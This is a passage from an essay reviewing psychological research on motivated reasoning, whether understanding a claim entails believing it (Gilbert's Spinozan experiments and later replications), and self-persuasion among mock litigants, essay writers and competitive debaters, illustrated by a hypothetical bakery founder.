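When Zimmermann offered students a large enough reward for remembering correctly, their memory of bad feedback improved. So at least some of them still had the information and could retrieve it when they had a reason to try. Bénabou and Tirole's model assumes this sort of selective memory, and their theory predicts the reward's effect. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, among managers who competed in repeated tournaments and learned their ranking each time. The managers remembered their past results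 as better than they had been, and those with rosier memories were more overconfident about the next round.

A founder could respond correctly to a bad quarter in April by lowering her forecast, and still be back at her old forecast by summer. To catch this error, she would have to compare her current forecast with a written record of what she had learned.

### People who approve of biased reasoning

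For the doctoral thesis *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) asked people what should guide their beliefs about matters of fact. Many approved of letting social and emotional goals influence those beliefs alongside accuracy, and approval was especially common for moral goals. Psychologists, by contrast, have usually assumed that people disapprove of motivated reasoning and so have to hide it from themselves, as in Kunda's "illusion of objectivity".

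Their answers also predicted how they reasoned. People who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias in Jettinghoff's experiments, and people who disapproved of them didn't. If people engaged in motivated reasoning only by hiding it from themselves, we would expect those who disapproved to show the bias too.

Some of this bias may even be reasonable. Kahan and colleagues point out that a person's opinion about climate change won't affect the climate but could lose them their friends, so it can be rational, in a narrow sense, to believe what one's friends believe. In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) built on this idea with a mathematical model in which changing a belief carries social and mental penalties. Their simulated agents show confirmation bias and polarization, which shows only that such penalties could produce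 these patterns. Hyland and Albarracin also describe studies in which American partisans greatly overestimated how harshly their own side would treat them for disagreeing. If that is typical, people are protecting themselves from penalties they mostly wouldn't face.

A bakery founder who says "I choose to believe in this place, because otherwise I couldn't get up at four in the morning" may be wrong about the bakery, but she isn't deceiving herself about why she is hopeful. Not everyone who approves of biased reasoning is this self-aware. Someone can think it is fine in general to let loyalty influence beliefs and still fail to notice that loyalty is why they just dismissed a particular study.

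Jettinghoff also found that people were more willing to count an anecdote, or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when they liked its conclusion. Jettinghoff presents this as a challenge to the Bayesian objection, which usually explains why people reject unwelcome information, not why they accept weak information they like as evidence. The challenge only partly succeeds, because Ruth was also right to trust a study more when it agreed with her.

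In the last two experiments, Jettinghoff gave people a moral reason to prefer one conclusion. Even those who had said that only evidence should guide beliefs became more willing to treat an anecdote as evidence when it supported that conclusion. These people are better candidates for self-deception than those who openly approve of bias, because they were doing something they had said nobody should do.

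## Experiments on understanding a claim without believing it

A founder might hope to avoid wishful thinking by only considering a hopeful forecast for her bakery and judging it later. An argument against relying on this policy has three premises:

1. Understanding a claim includes believing it, at least briefly.
2. Working through the case for a position moves a person's belief toward it.
3. The person doesn't notice the movement.

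If all three premises are true, she can't count on being able to explore ideas without believing them. Studies of people who argue an assigned side provide evidence about the second and third premises. Psychologists have tested the first by studying how people treat statements labeled "false".

If the founder believes the forecast only briefly, say for half a second, and then suspends judgment, her policy has worked. The argument works only if the belief lasts, at least when she is tired, busy or distracted.

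### Two ways to run a library

Premise 1 is the Spinozan view, named after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. René Descartes held the opposite (Cartesian) view, that people can understand a claim before judging it. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the two views to two libraries, each with a few million books, only a few of them fiction. In the Cartesian library, the librarian reads each new book and then tags it red if it is fiction or blue if it is nonfiction. In the Spinozan library, the librarian tags only the fiction, which saves a lot of work.

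Both libraries work equally well once the librarians have read every book. But suppose someone shelves a copy of *The War of the Worlds* before a librarian has read it. The book has no tag, so the Cartesian librarian knows that nobody has checked it, while the Spinozan librarian takes it for nonfiction.

Gilbert and colleagues realized they could tell the two systems apart by interrupting people just as they learned whether a claim was true. If the mind is Spinozan, the interruption should make people remember false claims as true, but not true claims as false. If it is Cartesian, the interruption should impair memory for true and false claims equally.

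They also had a reason to expect the Spinozan result. People automatically believe what they see, so a driver who sees oil on a desert road will react before working out that it's a mirage. If the ability to understand language evolved from perception, people may believe what they hear or read just as automatically.

### Gilbert's experiments

In the first experiment, 35 students tried to learn words that were supposedly Hopi. A computer showed them statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each, usually followed by the word "true" or "false" for three seconds. Sometimes a tone sounded just after this label appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Afterwards the computer asked questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" The words were nonsense, so students could know the answers only by remembering the labels.

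| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| True statements remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| False statements remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

The interruption did not harm students' memory of true statements but made them much worse at recognizing false ones, the pattern the Spinozan view predicts. But the analysis covered only 33 students, and each had only two false statements interrupted, so the drop from 55% to 35% represents about 13 answers. The rise in false statements remembered as true represents about eight, and a rise that large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

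The students might also have forgotten some labels and guessed "true". Gilbert and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this. When the test included statements that students had never seen, those who wrongly claimed to know the answer said "false" more often than "true". Students also took no longer to answer questions about interrupted statements than about other statements, and they would presumably have been slower if they had been unsure. Neither reason is decisive, because someone who remembers a statement but not its label may guess differently from someone who has never seen the statement, and people can guess quickly.

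Students could also answer "no information", but the instructions reserved this for statements that had come without a label. Students who knew there had been a label but couldn't remember it had no suitable button to press.

In the second experiment, women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy. Interruptions again affected only the false cases. The women correctly identified 65% of the fake smiles when they weren't interrupted and 35% when they were. It made no difference whether they learned that a smile was fake before or after seeing it. If forewarning doesn't help, a founder gains nothing by telling herself "this forecast may be nonsense" before reading it. But the analysis included only 18 women, and each saw just one interrupted fake smile labelled beforehand and one labelled afterwards, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from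 the warning.

The third experiment came closest to testing what happens when people merely consider a claim. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, including that it has white fur. They then saw more statements about glarks, judging some and only speed-reading others. They correctly rejected 83% of false statements they hadn't seen before, compared with 76% of those they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier. Students who had judged a false statement the first time did better when they saw it again, so the drop in accuracy came from reading without judging.

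A drop of seven or eight percentage points is small, and most students still rejected the false statements they had speed-read. The statements may also have seemed true because they were familiar, even if the students hadn't believed them while reading.

### The crime reports

In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested whether false statements affect judgments more serious than whether a twyrin is a doctor. People read reports of two crimes as the text moved across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. Some people read false statements that made a crime seem worse, and others read false statements that made it seem more excusable. A row of digits also moved across the screen, and half of the readers had to press a button whenever they saw a 5.

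Everyone then recommended a prison sentence of up to twenty years. These are the average recommendations:

| | False statements excused the crime | False statements made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who ignored the digits | 6 years | 7 years |
| Readers who watched for a 5 | just under 6 years | 11 years |

Details that the researchers had marked as false almost doubled the prison sentence that the distracted readers recommended. They also changed how dangerous these readers thought the criminal was, how much they liked him and how much they thought counseling would help. In a further experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how people judged a college student.

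This is good evidence that false information can distort a distracted person's judgment, but weaker evidence that understanding a claim includes believing it. A reader who is watching for a 5 may not notice that a sentence is red, and anyone who misses the color has good reason to believe a sentence in a crime report. The readers who could pay attention also understood the false details, but they discounted them almost completely.

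*Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) reviews the dispute and reports that Pantazi and colleagues found people tended to believe false information even without a distracting task. That would make false information more dangerous than Gilbert's results suggest, but it doesn't show whether people believed the information as soon as they understood it or later lost track of which information was labelled false.

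### Letting people say that they are unsure

If the bias toward "true" in these experiments came from guessing, it should disappear when people don't have to guess. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, asked people to judge whether information was true as soon as they encountered it, and to update their answer as they went on. People who could answer only "true" or "false" leaned toward "true" early on, but those who could also say they were undecided did not.

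Nobody in that study was distracted, so a defender of the Spinozan view could object that people may have had time to reject what they first believed. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, therefore repeated the test with a distraction. They showed 82 students silent clips of people who were lying or telling the truth about a holiday, each followed by the label "lie" or "truth". As in Gilbert's experiments, a tone interrupted some of the labels. Later the students saw a still image of each speaker and tried to remember the label.

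Students who had to choose between the two answers said "truth" for 56% of the interrupted clips and 47% of the others. Another group could also answer "unsure". Excluding those answers, this group said "truth" for 51% of the interrupted clips and 48% of the others. A difference this large between the groups would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

Street and Kingstone conclude that when people lose track of whether a claim was labeled true or false, they hold no belief about it, and make an informed guess only if someone demands an answer. Because most people tell the truth most of the time, "true" is usually the best guess. Where it isn't, people guess differently. Police officers, for example, tend to judge that suspects are lying.

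The Spinozan view can be defended against this result in two ways. The first defense is that people who answer "unsure" still believe the claim unconsciously. Street and Kingstone reply that Gilbert's evidence also consists of people's answers, so anyone who dismisses such answers must also dismiss the main evidence for the Spinozan view. The second defense is that people believe the claim weakly. Someone who gives a claim a credence of 55% might well press "unsure" when that option is offered and "true" when it isn't. This defense is hard to rule out, but it reduces premise 1 to the much weaker claim that understanding something makes it seem slightly more likely.

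### Which labels people remember

The Hopi statements were also much more informative when true than when false. Someone told that a twyrin is not a doctor learns almost nothing about what a twyrin is, so the students may have forgotten the "false" labels more easily because they weren't worth remembering.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov tested this in *Believe It or Not* (2005) by pairing faces with statements about the people shown. Some statements would tell you little if false, such as "this person walks barefoot to work", while others would tell you more, such as "this person owns a television". Interruptions produced Gilbert's pattern for the first kind. For the second kind, people remembered true and false statements equally well, whether or not they were interrupted.

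In *Thinking is Believing* (2014), the fullest recent defense of the Spinozan view, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum replies to this result. He argues that it would be odd for people to believe only those claims whose falsehood is uninformative, since they would have to understand a claim before they could tell which kind it was. He suggests a better explanation is that surprising falsehoods make people think. A student who learns that someone has no television will wonder whether that person is poor or lives in the woods, and so will remember the label better.

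That explanation is plausible, but it undermines the evidence from the Hopi experiment. If people remember a "false" label when it gives them something to think about, they will forget that a twyrin isn't a doctor, which gives them nothing to think about. They might then guess "true" without ever having believed the claim.

To settle the question, researchers have to separate what people remember from what they guess. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, did this with a statistical model, and registered their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. They showed 208 people sixty claims about invented brands, such as that a certain jam contained no additives. A green thumbs-up marked some claims as true, a red thumbs-down marked others as false, and twelve claims had no label. Three quarters of the labels were "true" for one group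 and "false" for the other.

If the mind tags only falsehoods, people should find it hard to tell claims labeled true from claims with no label, and should therefore remember "true" labels less well than "false" ones. The model estimates how often people really remembered a label by assuming that they guess when they don't. For a claim that someone recognizes:

share of correct answers = m + (1 − m) × g

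Here m is the chance that she remembers the label and g is the chance that she guesses it correctly if she doesn't. Putting the estimates from the experiment into this formula gives:

| Most labels were | Label on the claim | Remembered it (m) | Guessed it if not (g) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "true" | "true" | 62% | 38% | 76% |
| "true" | "false" | 66% | 19% | 73% |
| "false" | "true" | 61% | 20% | 69% |
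| "false" | "false" | 57% | 56% | 81% |

Actual memory for the two labels didn't differ significantly in either group, as the Cartesian view predicts. The last column alone could easily mislead a researcher. It makes people in the second group seem to remember falsehoods far better than truths, but only because they expected falsehoods and guessed accordingly.

This experiment is much larger than Gilbert's and better designed for measuring memory, but it has limits as a test of premise 1. Nobody was distracted, and remembering that a claim about jam had a green thumb isn't quite the same as believing the claim. A person with a Spinozan mind could believe every claim at first and still remember, as a separate fact, which ones had a green thumb.

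An earlier study by Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019) did distract people. Antes and colleagues report that distraction impaired memory of both "true" and "false" labels when the statements were trivia, but only of the "true" labels when they were nonsense statements like Gilbert's. The second result is the reverse of what Gilbert found. Nadarevic and Bell suggest that people tag a claim as true or false when the tag is informative, and otherwise may not.

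### Implausible claims

Gilbert and colleagues used nonsense words so that students couldn't judge the statements by what they already knew. Outside the laboratory, people almost always know something relevant, so Vorms, Harris and Hahn repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (2019). When the statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false, and when the statements were implausible, the reverse happened. The group published a full paper on the question, *Plausibility Matters*, in 2022.

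Informed guessing explains this easily, because someone who has forgotten the label on an unlikely statement will guess that it was false. The Spinozan view has more trouble with it. Its defenders could say that people believed each implausible statement at first, rejected it while it was still on the screen, and then failed to change their minds again when the word "true" appeared. That is possible, but it means that people can reject a claim because it seems unlikely, without being told it is false. Other researchers have had mixed results on whether plausibility affects memory of the labels, so this finding is less secure than the ones about guessing.

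Some experiments suggest that people notice falsehoods almost immediately. In *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) had people read simple statements one word at a time and say whether the last word was spelled correctly. People took longer to answer "yes" when the statement was false, even though its truth was irrelevant to the task, as if they had to overcome an involuntary "no". Gilead and colleagues later found a similar effect for opinions. When people judged the grammar of sentences such as "The Internet has made people more isolated", they said "yes" faster if they agreed with the sentence.

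These results suggest that people routinely check claims against what they know as they read, a process researchers call validation, whereas the Spinozan view holds that rejecting a claim takes effort. The results show that people can begin to resist a falsehood without deciding to. People may still believe a false sentence for a fraction of a second, since the delay appears only after the last word.

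Validation depends on what the reader already believes, which may be wrong. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, ran four experiments, the largest with 226 people, using claims about public controversies such as biofuels. When people had to judge whether claims were true, they made more mistakes about false claims that fitted their views. In the spelling task, people were slower to answer for false claims that conflicted with their views, but they answered about as quickly for false claims that agreed with their views as for true claims. This held when the researchers allowed for what people knew about each topic.

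The founder therefore has some automatic protection against false claims, but it is weakest where she needs it most. If she already believes that her bakery will survive, she will automatically doubt a pessimistic forecast but may not doubt a hopeful one that is false.

### Mandelbaum's defense

Most people will reject premise 1 when they test it on themselves. You can understand the sentence "dogs are made out of paper", and you are surely certain that you don't believe it. Mandelbaum replies that this certainty is weak evidence, because people often can't observe their beliefs by introspection. If someone asks whether you like pinto beans, you may have to recall whether you ordered them last week and infer your attitude from that, as another person would.

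People sometimes work out their attitudes in this way, and the choice blindness experiments show how easily false evidence can mislead them. But even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know which attitudes they hold. Being unsure about pinto beans is also a less extreme case than believing, without knowing it, that dogs are made out of paper. To make a convincing case for that hidden belief, Mandelbaum would need behavior that it explains, such as a brief reluctance to take a dog out in the rain.

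Mandelbaum treats belief as a matter of degree, which makes the claim milder than it sounds. In this view, considering a proposition raises a person's credence in it to a level that would usually affect behavior, though Mandelbaum leaves the exact level to experiments. People should also end up with many contradictory beliefs, since considering the opposite claim makes them believe that too. A founder who thinks about success and then about failure would gain some belief in both, so her overall estimate might not become more hopeful.

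Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from studies of false feedback. In 1975, Ross and colleagues gave people 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the real note in each pair. The researchers told some people that they had got 24 right and others that they had got 7 right, then explained that they had made up the scores in advance. People given high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and people given low scores still thought they were worse.

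In 1985, Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff repeated the experiment but told people beforehand that the feedback would be false. The feedback still affected their opinion of their own ability, which suggests that the effect doesn't arise only because beliefs are hard to give up. Mandelbaum argues that this rules out the explanation that people are just following a rule of thumb, "believe what you hear", because they could have dropped the rule once they knew it didn't apply.

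This result is a problem for anyone who thinks that people can simply set a claim aside. But a person who hears "correct" 24 times has a lot of time to think, and she may begin to notice what seems genuine about the notes she picked and come to trust her ability to recognize genuine ones. In that case, reasons she thought up herself have persuaded her, which would support premise 2 and not premise 1.

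Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, add evidence from the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. Repetition has this effect even on claims people know to be false, and it can raise the ratings of absurdities such as "The Earth is a perfect square". Porot and Mandelbaum think the simplest explanation is that exposure to a claim causes belief.

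Another explanation is that repeated statements are easier to read, and people treat ease as a sign of truth. Antes and colleagues describe experiments in which people more often judged a statement true if it was in clear print than in faint print. When Christian Unkelbach trained people on statements for which clear print was associated with falsehood, the effect reversed. If the illusory truth effect works the same way, it depends on a cue that people have learned to use when they judge a claim, and they needn't have believed the claim when they first read it.

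Porot and Mandelbaum also describe a separate system for rejecting claims, which checks whether a claim is plausible and whether its source is reliable. Using this system takes effort, and people do so mostly when they expect someone to challenge their beliefs. Porot and Mandelbaum accept that people in a skeptical frame of mind seem able to reject information quickly, so their view and the Cartesian one make much the same predictions about someone who reads critically and has time to think.

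### A duty to avoid bad claims

If understanding a claim makes people believe it, they may have to be more careful about what they read. Levy and Mandelbaum (2014) argue in *The Powers that Bind* that people have a duty to take this care. People can't decide to believe something, which makes it seem unfair to blame them for their beliefs, but they can decide what to read and whether to look at their phones while reading it. Once they know that considering a claim tends to produce a belief, or at least a state that affects behavior and often turns into a belief, they are responsible for that choice and have an obligation to avoid triggering unwarranted or immoral beliefs. Because the chapter gives readers this knowledge, Levy and Mandelbaum warn that they will have more obligations after finishing it than before.

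The inference from control to responsibility is reasonable. Someone who knows that she becomes aggressive when drunk can be at fault for drinking, even if she can't control her temper afterwards. Levy and Mandelbaum's interpretation of the experiments is weaker. In the crime-report study, false statements had a large effect on readers who were watching for a 5 but very little on those who weren't. This supports a duty to pay attention when reading doubtful claims, or to leave them until one can, rather than a general duty to avoid them.

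A duty to avoid bad claims could also make people's mistakes harder to correct. To avoid unwarranted claims, the founder must first decide which claims are unwarranted, and she will rely on her existing beliefs to do so. If she is wrongly sure that her bakery will survive, she will think she has a duty not to read the pessimistic adviser's report. Jurors, historians and fact-checkers also have to understand falsehoods to do their jobs.

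Levy and Mandelbaum could answer that a good reason to read something can outweigh the duty. That would excuse the juror but wouldn't help the founder, who would see no good reason to read the report. The duty is most convincing for claims that a person has already examined and rejected, because repetition could make them seem truer to her and she has little left to learn from them.

### What remains of premise 1

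Premise 1 is probably false if it means that people can't understand a claim without forming a lasting belief in it. Gilbert's main results came from small experiments in which people who had forgotten a label often had to guess. The bias shrank or reversed when later researchers let people say they were unsure, measured memory separately or used implausible statements. Nobody has ruled out a belief that lasts only an instant. Gilbert and colleagues say in a footnote that Spinoza's thesis requires only this, but such a brief belief wouldn't stop anyone from suspending judgment.

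People are still at risk of believing claims that are plausible, welcome or often repeated, especially when they are distracted. The founder can read a hopeful forecast carefully and leave open whether it is true. She should be more wary of a success story she half hears on the radio while counting change, because by the evening she may remember the story but forget that the presenter called it a myth. If she builds the case for the forecast herself, her belief may change for a reason that doesn't depend on premise 1.

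## People who argue an assigned side

A founder who writes the best case she can for her bakery's survival may come to believe it more than she did before. This would be self-persuasion, in which having to argue for a position moves a person's own belief toward it. The argument against relying on merely considering ideas holds only if self-persuasion is real (premise 2) and hard for the person to notice (premise 3).

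A lawyer's belief in a client is weak evidence that arguing a side changes what people believe, because the lawyer may have taken the case already believing in it. Researchers therefore assign sides at random, so that the two groups start with the same beliefs on average.

### Mock litigants

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a series of experiments in which students played the two sides of a lawsuit. An injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and each pair of students had to agree on a settlement or accept a judge's ruling. Both sides and the judge read the same file. Before negotiating, the students guessed what the judge would award. In a 1993 experiment with 160 students, the plaintiffs guessed $38,953 on average and the defendants $24,426. Their views of a fair settlement also differed by nearly $18,000.

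In a later experiment, some students learned their side only after reading the file. They had just as much to gain from winning, but they showed no such bias. The bias therefore seems to arise while people read, as they give more weight to whatever helps their side. The founder can't copy these students, because she knows her side before she opens her accounts.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Students who knew their side while reading were again less likely to settle, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and one of the statistical analyses favored no effect. They still count the replication as a success because the results went in the same direction. Students who knew their side settled less often because they weighed the legal arguments in its favor.

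The students also seem not to have noticed their bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report that warning people about it made no difference. Those who heard the warning expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune, much like the people in the studies of the bias blind spot.

Babcock and colleagues then tested a more specific instruction on 49 pairs of business students. They told 23 of the pairs that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list some. The average gap between the plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the other 26. One of the pairs who made lists failed to settle, compared with nine of the others.

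The smaller gap is only a rough estimate, and a bias of more than $10,000 could have remained. The instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants that judges often award more than defendants expect, so students could have adjusted their guesses without changing their view of the case. But the earlier warnings had no effect, which suggests that the lists caused most of the reduction in the gap.

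Being assigned a side can also sway people with legal training. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, describes a study by Eigen and Listokin of law students in moot court competitions, where they argue practice appeals. The researchers assigned the sides at random, and the students came to think that both the evidence and morality favored their own. In another study, psychologists rated how dangerous the same defendants were. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher ratings than those who thought the defense had.

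Loyalty to a client could explain some of this bias. But *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes an unpublished study in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. Their judgments favored the side they worked for, even though they were told to be fair and objective, and they came to want that side to win. Spamann (2024) adds that this kind of bias persists after people give up the role, when they no longer have a duty to anyone. An assigned role can therefore make people want one side to win, and they can keep wanting it after the role ends.

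### Essays against one's own view

The mock litigants stood to gain if their side did well. An older line of research is about people who argue for something that would cost them money. It grew out of Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. According to the theory, a student who writes an essay in favor of higher tuition fees will feel this discomfort and may relieve it by deciding that higher fees aren't so bad. Many researchers thought this happens only if she feels free to refuse, because otherwise she can blame the experimenter for the essay.

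In a 1983 experiment, Croyle and Cooper found that students who felt free to refuse to argue an assigned side changed their attitudes more than students who were simply told to argue it. The difference was 2.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large, and each group had only ten students.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. In most of the laboratories, students heard that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. Two groups then had up to five minutes to write arguments for the rise. The experimenter told one group to begin and reminded the other that taking part was voluntary. A third group heard the same reminder but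 suggested other policies for the university to look into. All the students then rated the rise from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favor), and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

| Task | Rating afterwards | Change since the first survey |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, simply told to begin | 2.66 | +0.97 |
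| Wrote about other policies | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Free choice made no difference. But students who argued for the policy ended up about half a point (about a quarter of a standard deviation) more favorable to it than students who wrote about something else. They still firmly opposed it, with an average rating of 2.6 out of 9. The students who wrote about something else also became less opposed, so only comparing ratings before and after the essay would have made its effect look twice as large.

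Critics replied that the students the experimenter just told to begin still felt fairly free to refuse, rating their freedom at 4.4 out of 9. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings from such groups, and researchers still counted those studies as evidence for the theory. The dispute matters more for dissonance theory than for self-persuasion, because both groups shifted toward the side they argued.

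Discomfort doesn't seem to explain the shift very well. Students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted than the others, but those who felt most conflicted ended up least favorable to it. That could be because students with the strongest views felt the most conflict and were the hardest to persuade. A simpler explanation for the shift, which Vaidis and colleagues can't rule out, is that students who spent five minutes looking for reasons to raise fees found some they thought were good.

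If so, they may not have made a mistake. A student learns something by thinking for the first time about what higher fees could pay for, and should perhaps become a little less opposed to them. The essay experiment therefore shows that arguing a case changes people's beliefs, but not that it changes them more than the arguments justify. To test that, researchers need some people to argue each side of the same question, and preferably to hear each other out afterwards.

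### Debating tournaments

Competitive debaters argue sides that the organizers assign at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. The 19 motions covered subjects such as free movement within the European Union and breaking up big technology companies. For each motion, the debaters learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and debated for about an hour.

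Just before and just after each debate, the debaters answered three kinds of question. They estimated the probability of factual claims that would help one side, such as whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought that Europe's open-border area did their country more harm than good. They also estimated how likely it was that the side proposing the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms. This measured their confidence in the case itself, because their own debate didn't count. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one of the sides. The table gives the gap between people arguing for and against a motion:

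| Measure | Gap before the debate | In standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts | 7.2 points out of 100 | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the proposing side | 5.9 points out of 100 | 0.23 | 7.9 points |
| Donations | 0.1 of a step on a nine-step scale | 0.05 | 0.2 of a step |

The first two gaps are clear evidence that the debaters persuaded themselves after only 15 minutes of preparation. The gap in donations before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance. The debaters knew that the draw was random, so they had no reason to treat their side as a hint about the truth. They probably weren't trying to please the researchers either, because excluding the 19% who guessed roughly what the study was about didn't shrink the effects.

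These gaps are still fairly small. If a neutral person would give a statement a 50% chance of being true, a gap of seven points means one side says about 53% or 54% and the other 46% or 47%. Across the three measures, the average effect was about 21% as large as the average effect in seven laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that large laboratory effects are easier to publish, and that experimenters choose topics on which people are easily swayed. Some laboratory effects have already shrunk. Hippel and Hoeppner's estimates of bias among mock litigants, for example, were about half the original ones.

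The researchers paid debaters for accuracy on the first two measures. Each answer gave them a chance of winning a prize:

chance of winning = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and a person does best on average by stating her real credence. At the online tournaments, the prize was €5 for some questions and €50 for others. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the €5 prize and 8.1 with the €50 prize. The gap in confidence was 9 points with the smaller prize and 5 with the larger one, but a difference of that size could have been due to chance.

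Raising the prize tenfold was a weaker test than it sounds. Suppose a debater's evidence supports a probability of 50%, but preparing her speech has moved her estimate to 54%. On average, this lowers her chance of winning the prize by 0.04², or 0.16 percentage points. She loses less than a cent with the small prize and 8 cents with the large one. Schwardmann and colleagues put the cost at about €2 for the large prize, but they compared the debaters with the tournament's adjudicators, who had no side to argue and may also have known more. The result is therefore weak evidence of what people would do if a mistake could cost them their savings.

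An hour of debate didn't clearly reduce self-persuasion either. Debaters at the online tournaments did listen, since the number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 on average. Yet the gap between the two sides' factual beliefs narrowed only slightly, and the gap in confidence didn't narrow at all, although the study could have missed a modest change. The next day, after at least one unrelated debate, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as just after the original debate. If the two sides had differed only because they had thought of different arguments, we would expect an hour of sharing them to have closed much more of the gap.

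People assigned a side probably shift toward it partly because they don't allow for having looked mostly for arguments that support it. Before the online debates, debaters could think of about 3.6 arguments for their own side and 2.8 for the other. Someone who has spent most of 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side should expect to find more of them, and shouldn't take the difference as a sign that her side is stronger. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. The rest may come from judging one's own arguments too kindly or from wanting to win.

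Among debaters with more years of practice, factual beliefs shifted about half as much as among newer debaters, but confidence in the assigned side shifted just as much.

The online adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted this. They expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs (the actual gap at those tournaments was 7.8) and 7.7 points in confidence (the actual gap was 7.2). The survey asked them to predict each side's answers separately, which may have hinted that the answers would differ. Even so, people in this community evidently know that debaters persuade themselves of the side they argue.

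The researchers didn't ask debaters whether they had noticed their beliefs change, so the study tests premise 3 only indirectly. A debater who knew that her side had pushed her estimate four points too high could have subtracted four points and improved her chance of a prize. Most debaters evidently didn't correct themselves enough. Like the mock litigants who had heard about the bias, they may have known that it affects people in their position without thinking that it was affecting them.

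### Posing as an opponent

In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) asked some people not only to argue convincingly for a view they opposed, as debaters do, but also to pass as someone who really held it. The name comes from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person. The 203 participants, mostly American students, first said where they stood on a divisive issue such as abortion law. The researchers then randomly assigned half to defend their own view and half to defend the opposite one. Some wrote an essay, and others debated by anonymous text chat with someone who shared their original opinion. They earned a bonus if other participants thought they had the better argument and weren't pretending.

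People who wrote in favor of the opposing view moved toward it by 0.91 standard deviations. Those who debated for it moved by 0.51 or 0.61 (the paper gives both figures). These are large changes, but some people who defended their own view also moved a little toward the other side. Allowing for that, defending the opposing view made a difference of 0.78 standard deviations in writing and 0.42 in debate. Two to six weeks later, the difference was the same size in writing but had fallen to 0.22 in debate, which could have been due to chance.

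The comparison between writing and debate isn't reliable. The researchers didn't assign people to one or the other at random, and they ran the writing sessions later, with only 52 people. They also had no group that did neither. Everyone in the study was willing to discuss the issue, which makes them easier to persuade than most people with strong opinions. Participants gave their opinions again right after being paid to impersonate an opponent, so some may still have been partly in character. But the effect of writing lasted too long for this to be the whole explanation. Some participants used AI language models to prepare, and may have done less of the thinking themselves.

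These shifts were much larger than the debaters', but the students rated how strongly they agreed with an opinion, while the debaters estimated the probability that factual claims were true. A student can move from "strongly agree" to "agree" on abortion law because she now sees that her opponents have a point, without changing her mind about any facts. The debaters' results are therefore a better guide to how much self-persuasion would distort the founder's forecast, and the students' results are a better guide to how it might change her opinion of a rival's business.

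### Whether it helps to believe what you say

Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others predicts that people who convince themselves of a claim will be better at persuading others of it. *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) tested this by asking people to write persuasively about a man they had seen in a series of videos. Some had to make him sound likable and others unlikable, and they could stop watching whenever they chose. People tended to stop early if the first videos suited their case. They came to believe what they were arguing, and those who believed it more wrote more convincing essays. But this doesn't prove that belief made the essays better, because someone who has seen only the man's good side also has better material for praising him.

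Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, gave people an intelligence test and then told some of them that they would have a chance to persuade others that they had done well. Those people became about six percentage points more confident in their performance, even though the researchers paid for accurate estimates. The researchers also gave people partly random feedback, which made some more confident than others by chance. Those who gained confidence this way were more persuasive when they later met the people they had to convince.

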